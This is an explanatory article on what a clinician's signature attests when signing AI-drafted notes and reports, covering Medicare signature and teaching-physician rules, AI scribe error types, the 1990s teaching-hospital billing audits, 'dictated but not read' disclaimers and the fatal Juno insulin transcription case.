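# Clinician sign-off on AI-drafted notes, radiology reads and patient messages

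## What a clinician's signature on a medical record means

A medical record is a hospital or clinic's file on a patient, including visit notes, orders, test results, scan reports and letters. Clinicians, meaning doctors, nurses and others who treat patients, add entries to it and sign them. Until recently, the clinician who signed an entry had usually written or dictated it. Software now does much of the writing. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the note, while other programs draft replies to patients' messages or reports on scans. A clinician should then review the draft, correct it and sign it. This sign-off makes the draft part of the official record or sends it to the patient, and it is the main safeguard against errors in the draft.

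A sizeable minority of US doctors now work this way. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question about uses, 28% used AI to document visit notes, charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024. 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients' messages. These categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added together, and they don't separate AI scribes from other documentation software. The survey's headline figure of 81% is less useful because it includes 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offers.

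Figures for hospitals look higher. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic records. By June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health system that had installed an AI scribe or was installing one, but this figure doesn't measure how many of their doctors use it. In Britain, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners who responded to the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* were using a scribe in August 2025, and another 39% planned to start soon.

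### What the record is for

Other clinicians are the record's most important readers. A night doctor who has never met the patient acts on the allergy list and working diagnosis in the notes, and often cannot ask whoever wrote them.

Payers read the record as well. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for care that the documentation supports. Its reviewers look for signed and dated entries from the people responsible for the care, and under CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) they may deny a claim without them. (CMS is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the programme.)

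The record is also evidence. When a patient sues for malpractice, the note may be the fullest surviving account of the visit. A CMS regulation (2020) requires hospitals to keep each record for at least five years and to release originals only in accordance with the law, a court order or a subpoena.

### The Medicare rule on signatures

That regulation, 42 CFR 482.24, also covers signatures. It is one of the conditions a hospital must meet to take part in Medicare. CMS requires every entry to be "legible, complete, dated, timed, and authenticated", on paper or electronically, by "the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service provided". The sentence setting out this requirement does not use the words "read" or "review".

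CMS's *Revised Appendix A, “Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals”* (2009), the guidance for inspectors who survey hospitals, requires each author to take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs, or that they are responsible for it, and that it is accurate. Nobody may lend a signature stamp or code to a colleague. The signature has to come after the text exists, so a doctor cannot approve a dictation before it is transcribed, or an electronic entry that cannot be displayed. A doctor who simply lets a deadline for objections pass has not authenticated the entry.

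This is stricter than the regulation itself, but it leaves little evidence. CMS accepts initials, a computer key or a code as authentication. An inspector can establish who signed and when, but the signature itself does not show how long the signer spent on the text.

Medicare's payment side uses a looser definition. There a handwritten signature is a mark signifying "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", in the wording of CMS, and the "or" matters, since a doctor can accept an obligation for a note without knowing what is in it. A doctor who uses a scribe signs to authenticate both the document and the care, and in the 2024 guidance need not record who did the transcribing. According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a notice from an association of providers of care for older people, the July 2025 version made explicit that a clinician must also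 sign records transcribed by AI or dictation software. One of the contractors that process Medicare claims has put the meaning of such a signature more narrowly. In Noridian's *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, the doctor who signs a scribe's note affirms that it "adequately documents the care provided". (Senior doctors who sign for trainees face further payment rules.)

### Five things a signature may attest

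Attestation is what the signer vouches for by signing. On a medical record it can be any of five things:

1. The signer gave the care: saw the patient, examined them, did the operation.
2. The signer wrote the text.
3. The signer read the text before signing.
4. The signer checked the text against its source, such as the audio, the transcript, the patient's chart or the images.
5. The signer accepts responsibility for the text, whoever wrote it.

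When a doctor types a note after seeing a patient, the first three nearly always go together, so nobody needs to ask which one the signature stands for. The fourth hardly arises, because the note comes from the doctor's memory.

Standards writers noticed long ago that the five can occur separately. HL7, a body that sets formats for exchanging health data, lists eighteen purposes for a digital signature in its *CodeSystem urn:iso-astm:E1762-95:2013* (2023), including authorship. A surgeon who must sign an operative report that someone else composed gives a "co-participant's" signature, which covers the care but not the writing. A physician who countersigns a spoken order that a nurse has already written down and carried out gives a "verification" signature. A senior doctor who signs a trainee's history and examination gives a "validation" signature, which admits the entry to the record. The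 list also includes a "source" signature for machine output such as the trace from a heart monitor.

None of the eighteen quite fits a doctor who approves text that a language model wrote. "Author" overstates how much the doctor wrote, and "verification" implies a check that may or may not have happened. In practice the doctor clicks the same button as for a typed note. For AI-drafted text, the first and fifth attestations are usually safe to assume, the second is false for much of the text, and the safeguard depends on the third and fourth.

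### From conversation to signed note

O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, break the path of an AI scribe note into five steps.

A microphone records the consultation, ideally with the patient's consent, and speech recognition software converts the audio into a transcript with each line labelled by speaker. Accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which counts the words the software gets wrong, drops or inserts compared with a reference transcript. Professional human transcribers have an error rate of about 6%. In a comparison of ten systems on narrated orthodontic records, the best commercial product reached 5.4%, so software can match people on average. But a low average error rate can still include serious mistakes. One system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to a minimum of ten minutes. Systems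 also often omit or mistranscribe short replies like "mm-hm", which can be a patient's only answer to a question. Error rates were also higher for Black patients than for white patients, and higher for non-native speakers of English than for native speakers.

In the third step a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turns the transcript into a draft note, sometimes also using the patient's existing record. Unlike transcription, this involves selecting what is clinically relevant, since most of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note, and arranging it under the usual headings. The draft for a 15-minute visit is ready in about a minute.

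The clinician then edits the draft. In simulations this took a mean of 4.5 minutes per note, according to O'Kane and colleagues, who add that few studies measure the editing burden. Some products keep the audio and transcript, so the clinician can check the draft against them, but others delete them. The clinician finally signs the note, and the text enters the record. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe the Amsterdam hospital OLVG, where the scribe is built into Epic. Elsewhere, clinicians often copy the note into the record by hand.

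Other uses of AI differ in the source, the reader or what the clinician signs. A drafted reply to a patient is based on a written message and a chart, which the clinician can still consult at sign-off, but it goes straight to the patient, who may act on it without another clinician seeing it. Image triage software flags scans or moves them up the queue, but drafts no text. The radiologist reads the images and signs their own report, so the main concern is a scan that the software wrongly leaves unflagged. A drafted radiology report is based on images, which the radiologist can look at again. Radiologists have often never met the patient, and by signing they attest mainly to having viewed the scan.

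### How drafts go wrong and how reviewers miss it

Researchers sort errors in AI drafts into four classes, using a scheme from *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) applied it to two commercial scribes in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, and Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) applied it to three commercial scribes in *One note in three*. The last example below comes from Biro and colleagues, and the others come from Fox and colleagues.

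| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something that was said or seen, and that matters, is missing | The doctor tells the patient the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis; the note has the advice and no diagnosis |
| Addition (often called a hallucination) | The draft states something the source does not contain | A telephone consultation comes back with findings from a physical examination |
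| Wrong output | The draft gets something in the source wrong | The grandmother's cancer appears against the patient's mother |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but does not belong there | The note dwells on steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit |

The classes don't cover every error. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace, but two products recorded the splint as applied. Studies also differ on how common each class is. Biro and colleagues found that omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Fox and colleagues found 23%, and argue that differences in how researchers count could produce gaps of that size.

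Some types of error are easier for a reviewer to find than others. Additions and wrong outputs are on the page, and Biro and colleagues point out that the reader only has to recognise that something is wrong. To find an omission, the reader has to remember what was said and notice that it's missing, which gets harder if the doctor has seen several more patients before reviewing the note.

A clinician may sign a note without noticing an error in plain view. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, with less checking than it needs. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes how this could happen at sign-off, when people short of time may accept fluent text that is wrong. Such text can include invented details. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a patient says the pain "started yesterday", and the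 note describes it as "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". Fox and colleagues expect signers to miss errors like this one, but did not test whether they do.

The catch rate, the share of errors in drafts that reviewers notice and correct before signing, would show how well sign-off works. If a batch of drafts contains ten errors and reviewers fix six, the catch rate is 60% and four errors enter the record. The rate is hard to measure because someone other than the reviewer has to know about all ten errors. Counting edits isn't enough, since a doctor may polish a sentence and leave the wrong dose next to it. Surveys aren't enough either, because doctors can report only the errors they noticed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% of the 141 scribe users reported errors often or always.

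### Why no program can certify a draft

Whether a clinical note is true depends on the conversation, body or image it describes, so software cannot verify it from the text alone. Software can confirm that no field is blank, that a dose falls within the normal range and that somebody signed. In one chest-pain consultation in the Fox and colleagues study, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That entry would pass all of those checks, and it could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

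Comparing the draft with its source works better, and AI checkers now do part of this well. On a benchmark that Fox and colleagues cite, a checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated summaries of hospital stays. But the benchmark only tests what a summary contains, and to flag an omission, a checker must also identify what mattered in the visit.

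The source can be wrong or incomplete. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes between doctor and patient. Of two AI scribes, one carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other carried 12. Of the ten mistakes in relaying the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A program comparing the notes with the interpreter's English would not have caught these errors. A recording also leaves out what a doctor feels when pressing on an abdomen, unless the doctor says it aloud. For a scan, the source is complete, but a program that checks the report must interpret the scan just as the report does, so it gives a second reading with errors of its own.

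There is also no fixed standard for what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had the same AI reviewer judge 1,295 suspected errors twice, changing only the instruction. The reviewer upheld 9.3% of them when told to reject any it defensibly could, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. Human experts differ too. In 2022, the team behind one of the consultation collections used in that study proposed checklists because its expert evaluators had disagreed substantially about generated notes.

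## Senior doctors co-signing trainees' notes and scan readings

Long before AI scribes existed, doctors were signing text they hadn't written. In a teaching hospital, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) often examines the patient and writes the note, and a senior doctor then co-signs it. The resident's note is a draft, much like an AI scribe's, except that the resident was in the room and can answer questions about the note.

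Medicare has argued with hospitals for more than fifty years about what a senior doctor's co-signature proves. The argument is mainly about money. Medicare pays for teaching hospitals in two ways, according to GAO's *Medicare* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency. Part A, the hospital insurance, covers part of the residents' salaries and part of the time seniors spend teaching them, which together cost about $8 billion in 1996. Part B pays doctors' fees for individual services. A senior who bills Part B for a visit that a resident handled alone is charging for work that Part A has already covered.

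### What the senior must have done

To prevent this, CMS pays the senior's fee only if the senior performed the service or was present for the key part (42 CFR 415.172). In surgery, the senior must be there for all the critical portions but can miss the opening and closing of the wound. In an endoscopy, where the doctor looks inside the body with a camera, the senior must be present for the entire viewing. For an ordinary visit, the senior must be there in person for the part that determines how much Medicare pays, although a video link is enough outside metropolitan areas. The medical record must document the senior's presence.

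For years CMS also gave doctors sample wording. Under *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), an update to the manual for contractors that process claims, a senior could write "I saw and evaluated the patient" and add that they agreed with the resident's findings and plan. CMS did not accept a signature alone, "Seen and agree", or "Agree with above" followed by a signature, because such entries did not make clear whether the senior had been present, had evaluated the patient or had played any part in planning the care.

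The acceptable and unacceptable phrases differ by only a few words, and a doctor who never entered the room could type either. But the longer version commits the senior to a specific claim, which an investigator can check against a rota or an operating schedule. CMS's most convincing samples are those in which the senior disagrees with the trainee, because such a note is hard to write without having thought about the patient. In one, the senior writes that the picture "is more consistent with pericarditis than myocardial ischemia", meaning an inflamed lining around the heart rather than a poor blood supply to it, and starts a different treatment.

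Macros, commands that insert preset text, make routine agreement easier to record. CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024) allows doctors to use a macro if they add it personally in a password-protected system. The note must also describe what happened to the patient that day, and CMS treats a note made only of macros as insufficient.

In one setting, the senior does not have to see the patient. Under 42 CFR 415.174, certain primary care clinics can bill for simpler visits that residents conduct alone, provided the resident has completed more than six months of training. The senior may direct no more than four residents at a time and can have no other duties during that time. During each visit or immediately afterwards, the senior must review the patient's history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatments with the resident. Of the Medicare arrangements,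 this is probably the closest to a clinician checking a draft, because the senior relies on someone else's account of the visit. CMS compensates for this by limiting the senior's workload and requiring a prompt conversation.

### Why countersigning a scan report earns nothing

Scans have a separate rule, 42 CFR 415.180, under which CMS pays for an interpretation if a physician other than a resident "performed or reviewed" it. The senior doctor doesn't have to be present when the resident reads the scan, because the images can be reviewed later.

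Under the 2011 manual text, when a resident prepares and signs the report, the senior doctor must indicate that they have personally reviewed both the image and the resident's interpretation, and must either agree with the findings or edit them. CMS does not pay a senior doctor who only countersigns. UTHealth Houston's *Teaching Physician Attestations*, a compliance page for the university's doctors, repeats the rule and offers a model sentence that begins "I have personally reviewed the CT scan".

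The rule exists partly to prevent double payment, since Medicare already funds a resident's unaided reading through the hospital. It also makes medical sense, because a senior doctor who reads only the report can correct its grammar and notice contradictions but cannot discover that the resident missed a fracture. CMS requires the fourth of the five attestations, a check against the source, and does not treat a signature as proof of it.

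If the senior's signature is the only one on the report, however, Medicare assumes that the senior interpreted the scan personally, according to the 2011 CMS text. Two identical reports could therefore need different statements, depending on whether the resident had signed. This convention dates from before software could draft a radiology report.

The written requirements have since become less detailed. The regulation once had a paragraph on documenting these reviews, but in the July 2026 text it is blank and marked as reserved. The 2024 booklet's general rule covers interpretations that a physician other than a resident performs, and omits the word "reviewed", which is still in the regulation. Outside metropolitan areas, CMS may also pay when a resident interprets the scan with the senior doctor present by video link. Documentation still matters to prosecutors, though. Greeson, a lawyer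 who advises radiologists, has cited a small settlement between the Justice Department and an academic medical centre as a reminder to senior doctors to record that they reviewed a resident's reading and whether they agreed with it or edited it.

### From rewriting the note to verifying it

Until 2018, a senior doctor working with a medical student had to rewrite much of the student's note. The student could record some parts, such as the patient's family history, but the senior had to repeat the physical examination and write it up again. To reduce paperwork, CMS's *E/M Service Documentation Provided by Students (Manual Update)* (2018) allowed the senior to verify the student's text in the record instead of rewriting it. (E/M stands for evaluation and management, the billing term for ordinary visits.) The senior must still personally perform or repeat the examination and make the medical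 decisions.

Under CMS's *Simplifying Documentation Requirements*, contractors will consider the verification requirement met if the senior signs and dates the student's entry. A signature therefore counts as evidence that the senior verified the text, even though it shows only that the senior signed it.

CMS's *Documentation of Evaluation and Management Services of Teaching Physicians* (2019) allows notes by physicians, residents or nurses to show that the senior doctor was present. The previous version expressly ruled out relying on the resident's account. The 2019 version also drops the sample phrases, including "Seen and agree", which had been listed as unacceptable.

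In 2020 CMS turned this into a general principle. CodingIntel's *The world as we knew it* explains that a clinician who bills for a service can now "review and verify, rather than re-document" information from residents, nurses, students and other members of the team. ICD10monitor's *A Signature Argument* argues that this changed little, because the conditions for payment had hardly required signatures before, and a missing signature might get a hospital cited without obliging the doctor to return the fee.

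After all of these changes, CMS still required the senior doctor to be present for the key part of the service, but it had given up a piece of evidence that the doctor had thought about the findings. Rewriting a note was tedious, and much of the result was probably duplication, but it made the doctor think about each finding at least briefly. A doctor who signs someone else's note may think about it just as carefully or may not read it, and the record will look the same.

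### The audits of teaching hospitals

The federal government had already found that a co-signature can prove little. In 1971, GAO examined senior doctors' claims and found that 67% did not adequately document that the senior was present when a resident provided the service. In 1986, it found the same problem in 49% of claims.

The first big settlement came at the University of Pennsylvania. Federal auditors compared the bills for a random sample of 100 Medicare hospital admissions from 1993 with the medical records. According to the *Status Report--Office of Inspector General/Department of Justice Joint Project*, published in March 1996 by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, CMS's parent department), the auditors accepted a note in the senior's own hand. If a resident had written the note, they looked in it for any indication that a senior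 had been there. They found none for the services they questioned. People at the hospital told them that residents usually performed the consultations and might or might not call the senior to discuss the case.

The auditors also found many bills for more complex care than the records supported. Of the bills at the wrong level, 94% were too high.

The university's physician practices, a group of about 600 doctors, agreed on December 12, 1995, to pay $30,013,490. According to the University of Pennsylvania Health System's *Dean Kelley's Statement on the $30 Million Settlement in Medicare Costs* (1995), $10 million was for alleged billing errors between 1989 and 1994 and $20 million was a penalty. The practices denied wrongdoing, and the dean said that nobody had questioned the quality of care. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that the audit had disclosed "false Medicare bills".

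It is harder to say whether the seniors had really been absent. *Med center settles claims with 30 mil payment* (1995), a report in the student newspaper The Daily Pennsylvanian, stated that some faculty doctors had signed charts saying they provided services that residents had performed. GAO later reviewed the auditors' working papers and found that seniors had not always documented their presence. That could be enough to lose the fee, but it didn't mean they had been elsewhere. The inspector general had publicly cited doctors who billed for days when they were on leave or out of town. GAO found no convincing evidence of this in the papers from Pennsylvania or from Thomas Jefferson University, the next institution to settle.

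The audits are good evidence that signatures did not reliably prove care, but much weaker evidence about how often the care itself was missing. GAO explains that the auditors would not accept a countersignature alone because it could mean either that the senior had taken part in the service or that the senior had read the resident's note afterwards as part of ordinary teaching. They did accept one if something else in the record indicated that the senior had been with the patient. Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center had told its doctors in its 1991 billing policy that a countersignature verified only that the senior had reviewed the note.

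The government expanded the project to other hospitals under the name Physicians at Teaching Hospitals, or PATH. By the end of April 1998 it had resolved six audits, with very different results:

| Institution | Resolved | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | December 1995 | $30.0 million |
| Thomas Jefferson University | August 1996 | $12.0 million |
| Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center | April 1997 | None |
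| Yale University | October 1997 | None |
| University of Virginia | November 1997 | $8.6 million |
| University of Pittsburgh | March 1998 | $17.0 million |

The auditors at Dartmouth stopped after ten months, when they had reviewed about half the sample and found $778 in overpayments. Dartmouth put its own costs at about $1.7 million. A Justice Department official had earlier called Dartmouth's billing guidance for senior doctors the best he had ever seen. This suggests that clear instructions helped, though evidence from one hospital isn't enough to establish that. At Jefferson, feedback alone does not seem to have been enough. Medicare's local contractor reviewed billing there in 1981, 1986 and 1988 and reported noncompliance rates of 15%, 45% and 69%.

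Hospitals complained that the government was enforcing a rule it had never properly explained. The AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, described almost thirty years of confusion over what senior doctors had to do and document. In a 1994 internal memo, the agency that then ran Medicare admitted that its instructions on physical presence were ambiguous and that it had not enforced them vigorously. Dartmouth's contractor had accepted countersignatures as evidence of presence until 1993. GAO nonetheless concluded that the requirement was longstanding and the audits lawful. The government eventually limited the audits to institutions whose contractors had given clear guidance, and Relias Media's *PATH guidelines change to alleviate concern* reported that 16 of 49 institutions dropped out as a result.

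The settlement figures don't reliably show how much error the auditors found. The Justice Department calculated them by projecting results from one year of inpatient care onto several years and onto outpatient care. GAO said this was not statistically valid, although it was permissible in a negotiation. The hospitals had strong reasons to settle, because under the False Claims Act the government could recover triple damages plus $5,000 to $10,000 for each false claim. Pennsylvania faced an allegation covering 1.4 million claims. If a court had found only 2% of them false, the penalties alone could have reached about $280 million.

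Liability under the act requires a "knowing" false claim, but the act defines knowing to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A doctor can therefore be liable without intending fraud, and having signed without looking is not a safe defence.

The courts had little chance to decide what a co-signature proves, because the institutions in the table either settled or faced no enforcement action. When the AAMC and other medical groups sued to stop the project, a federal court dismissed the case in April 1998 because the plaintiffs were not challenging any actual enforcement action. Even a ruling on billing would not have settled whether a senior doctor who co-signs is liable to a patient harmed by the resident. The senior may owe the patient a duty because they were supervising the resident, whether or not they signed.

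In 2003 Johns Hopkins settled similar allegations that it had billed for faculty doctors without documenting their personal involvement, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The government contended that residents or interns had delivered the care. American Medical News' *Physicians settle Medicare billing charges* (2004) reported that Temple University's physicians would pay nearly $1.9 million over inadequately documented claims from 1995 and 1996.

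### How overnight preliminary reads work

In radiology, the senior doctor often checks a resident's draft only after someone has acted on it. At night, a resident may be reading scans with no senior radiologist in the department. The resident writes a preliminary read and phones the treating doctor about anything urgent. The treating doctor can't wait until morning for the senior's review, so the patient may go to surgery or go home based on the resident's opinion.

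A senior radiologist later opens the same images and the resident's text, then approves or changes the text, which becomes the final report. If a change affects treatment, somebody has to tell the ward or find a patient who has already left. The final report can be correct even though the patient spent the night on the wrong treatment. But with an AI scribe, the doctor normally signs the note before anybody else relies on it.

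When a senior radiologist rereads a resident's scan, the hospital can count how often the two readings differ. Radiologists usually separate major discrepancies, which could change a patient's care, from minor ones. These counts don't quite measure how well sign-off works. Suppose residents read 1,000 scans overnight and seniors make major changes to 20 of the reports. The major discrepancy rate is 2%, but the seniors could have caught almost any share of the residents' major errors, because nobody has checked the other 980 reports for errors that both readers missed. Some of the 20 changes may also be wrong, since the senior's reading is only a second opinion until surgery, a later scan or the patient's recovery shows who was right.

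A low rate is particularly hard to interpret because it could mean that the residents are good or that the seniors are approving reports too quickly. A senior who reads the resident's text before looking at the images may also be inclined to see what it describes, much as a clinician with automation bias accepts a machine's output. The clearest test would be to have seniors interpret a sample of scans without seeing the residents' reports, then compare their interpretations with those reports.

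Computer logs could also help check whether seniors reviewed scans before signing, since hospital imaging systems can record when a user opened a scan and reporting systems can record when that user signed the report. A senior would struggle to defend signing a report without opening the images. But a log can't show that anyone looked carefully, and CMS's payment rules depend on what the senior states. The auditors of the 1990s worked from the notes in the chart, so their findings don't show how long seniors spent reading what they co-signed.

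### Why the second look at a scan is a stronger check

Despite these gaps, a senior doctor reviewing a resident's scan report has a better source to check against than most people who sign drafts. The images are complete and don't change, so the senior can read them before the resident's text and find omissions without relying on memory.

This is harder to do with a note. Under CMS's 2011 manual, when a resident admits a patient late at night, a senior who first sees the patient the next day must do so in person and record any changes since the resident's note. The senior does carry out a real second examination, but the patient has had several more hours to get better or worse. If the resident heard clear lungs and the senior hears a crackle, the resident may have missed it or it may be new.

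Counting discrepancies is also useful, though the rate needs careful interpretation. If the senior doctor's edits don't overwrite the resident's draft, the department can compare the two versions and see which residents, kinds of scan and hours of the night produce the most changes.

The resident can also explain the reading. A senior who is puzzled by a report can ask what the resident saw and where, and may learn that the resident had spoken to the surgeon or looked at an older scan. The ACGME, which accredits US residency programmes, regards this conversation as part of supervision. Its May 2025 guidance requires seniors who directly supervise radiology trainees remotely to discuss each case with them, using software that lets both share their screens, and recommends that both have cameras. The guidance contrasts this with having the trainee write a preliminary interpretation that a remote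 senior signs off independently, although it acknowledges that some busy services rely on trainees working that way. If the senior corrects the report without telling the resident, the next doctor to open the record gets the right answer, but the resident may miss a similar fracture again.

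## "Dictated but not read": disclaimers on unreviewed records

Many doctors dictate their notes and letters. For decades, a transcriptionist typed up the recording and returned the text for the doctor to check and sign. If the doctor was slow to do this, the office could stamp the text "dictated but not read" and file it or post it to the referring doctor. In Medical Economics' *Dictated, but not read*, a practice that produced more notes than it had time to review asks whether stamping them is a problem. The answer is yes, partly because one missing "not" can reverse the doctor's meaning.

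The stamp is supposed to be temporary. But *Dictated but not read* (2016), from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in legal cases, explains that some doctors review the text several days later and others never do. If the doctor never reviews it, the stamp stays on the record permanently.

### What each disclaimer takes back

A doctor who signs a dictated note without a disclaimer seems to claim to have given the care, composed the words and read the typed version, and to be responsible for it. A doctor who adds the "dictated but not read" stamp withdraws the claim to have read the text, and so any claim to have checked it against the recording. The doctor still claims to have given the care and composed the words. The stamp includes nothing about responsibility, though some doctors presumably hope it will reduce theirs.

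Speech recognition software brought a different kind of disclaimer, in which the clinician claims to have checked the text without guaranteeing that it is correct. A doctor writing in KevinMD's *Transcription troubles* (2023) remembers an emergency department note with nine errors in ten run-on sentences. It ended with a warning that voice recognition might have caused errors but "every effort has been made to ensure its accuracy".

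In some versions, doctors go further by denying responsibility for errors or asking the next clinician to find them. In 2016 Horty Springer, a US healthcare law firm, quoted several disclaimers that a Medicare contractor had come across, including "I am not responsible for errors due to transcription". A 2022 advisory from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reproduces one with an instruction to "recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred".

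The newest disclaimer states that AI helped write the note. If it also states that the doctor reviewed the text, the doctor is disclaiming only authorship. *Virtual Scribing* (2024), from the malpractice insurer COPIC, strongly recommends disclosing the use of AI, although it adds that no regulation required this. The University of Calgary's Cumming School of Medicine gives its medical students suggested wording.

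### What review removed from dictated notes

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on what reviewers catch in dictated text. In the system it studied, software converted the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

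The sample was 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at hospitals in Massachusetts and Colorado. For each note, a student working under two doctors replayed the recording at different speeds and wrote a reference transcript. Two annotators then compared all three versions of the note with this transcript. The researchers called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or litigation.

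| Version | Errors per 100 words | Total errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | 7.4 | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

Most of the improvement came before the doctor opened the note. The number of errors fell by 94% at the transcriptionist's stage, and the remaining errors fell by 29% at the doctor's. Doctors did better on the errors that mattered, which fell by about half. In discharge summaries, which other clinicians rely on when a patient moves between care settings, total errors fell by only 16% at the doctor's stage.

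These figures only approximate a catch rate, because doctors can introduce new mistakes while editing. The comparison is also a little unfair to the doctors, since transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors and most of what remained involved ordinary English words that a busy reader might reasonably leave alone.

Some of the remaining errors were serious, though. One doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note listed a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain. Another signed note recorded a "grown mass" instead of a groin mass.

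The clearest sign that doctors hadn't read their notes was unfilled blanks. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a gap with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. An attentive reader would be unlikely to leave such a gap, so these notes were probably dictated but not read, even though they carried no disclaimer saying so.

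The study included only notes that went through one vendor's system. Each annotator missed about a fifth of the errors that the other found, so the true counts are probably higher. The annotators checked the notes against the recordings, so if a doctor dictated the wrong dose, an accurate transcript of it counted as correct.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how long notes waited for a signature after coming back from the transcriptionist. The median was just under a day, the mean was four and a half days, and the longest wait was 146 days. Other users of the record could open the notes in the meantime. A "not read" stamp is most useful during this wait, because a colleague may have to act on text that its author hasn't seen.

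### What changed when the transcriptionist left

Many hospitals have since moved to systems in which doctors dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves. In an Australian study by Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2017), emergency department clinicians took 18% longer with speech recognition than with a keyboard and mouse, and their documents contained 4.3 times as many errors.

The software has improved a great deal since then. In the orthodontic comparison that O'Kane and colleagues describe, an experimental system that combined speech recognition with a large language model got 3.7% of words wrong, fewer than professional transcribers typically do.

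But an AI scribe also summarises, which produces a different kind of error. O'Kane and colleagues cite invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences. If left uncorrected, 44% of the invented sentences could have changed the patient's diagnosis or management.

Their review also gives the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%, shown in the table above, as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but transcriptionists accounted for most of the fall, and a doctor who signs an AI scribe's draft usually has no transcriptionist in between. The doctors' own part, from 14.7% to 7.8%, is the closer comparison. Even that may be too optimistic for AI drafts, because an invented examination finding in a well-written sentence doesn't look wrong the way dictation errors often do. Wynn's *Shortcomings in Speech-Recognition Technology*, an article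 in the journal of the US association for health records professionals, lists "sing-along transplant" for a single lung transplant and "Cheerio insufficiency" for arterial insufficiency.

### The Juno verdict

Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old with diabetes, died in Alabama in 2008 after someone acted on an unread transcript. She had gone home from Thomas Hospital on March 18 after treatment for a clogged dialysis port. She soon needed more care, and her doctor sent her to a rehabilitation facility.

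The doctor had dictated a discharge summary with eight units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin. The typed version had 80. According to Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*, the hospital's transcription vendor was Precyse Solutions, and the work went to two companies in India, Medusind and Sam Tech. The doctor didn't know the hospital outsourced its transcription.

Accounts differ on who or what first got the number wrong. Business Alabama, relying largely on the family's lawyer, reports that a transcriptionist misheard the dictation. Wynn attributes the 80 to speech recognition software and writes that the transcriptionist and the quality reviewers then missed it. The Joint Commission also treats it as a speech recognition error.

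Several people could have caught the error. The transcripts were supposed to pass through reviewers in Mumbai and Atlanta, but the family's lawyer said nobody followed the procedure. The doctor was supposed to check the summary but had not yet done so when a nurse at the hospital needed Juno's medication details for the transfer. The correct forms were unavailable because the records department was scanning them. According to *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* (Rubin, Russell and Cohn, 2013), the nurse took the dose from the unsigned summary and wrote it on an admission order that already carried the doctor's signature.

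That turned an unchecked number into what looked like a doctor's order. The signature came before the text, a sequence that CMS's guidance for hospital inspectors rules out. Staff at the rehabilitation facility gave Juno 80 units. Her heart and breathing stopped, she never regained consciousness, and she died on March 27. Rubin and colleagues point out that neither the nurse nor anyone at the facility questioned the size of the dose, although a quick look at a drug reference might have prompted a call to the doctor or a pharmacist.

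In December 2012 a jury awarded the family $140 million in punitive damages, twice what their lawyer had suggested. The sum therefore reflects the jury's view of the defendants' conduct, not the family's loss. The jury had heard that outsourcing saved the hospital about two cents a line, and that the Indian companies worked to lower accuracy standards than American ones. It held the hospital and the three transcription companies responsible. Wynn writes that the family also sued the doctor, the rehabilitation facility and the nurse who gave the insulin, and that the jury did not hold them responsible. Rubin and colleagues, however, list only the hospital and the companies as defendants.

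The hospital called the verdict excessive and planned to appeal, according to the Associated Press' *Ala. hospital must pay $140M in ex-patient's death* (2012). The hospital, Precyse and Medusind later settled confidentially, while Sam Tech didn't contest the verdict. The amount the family received is not public.

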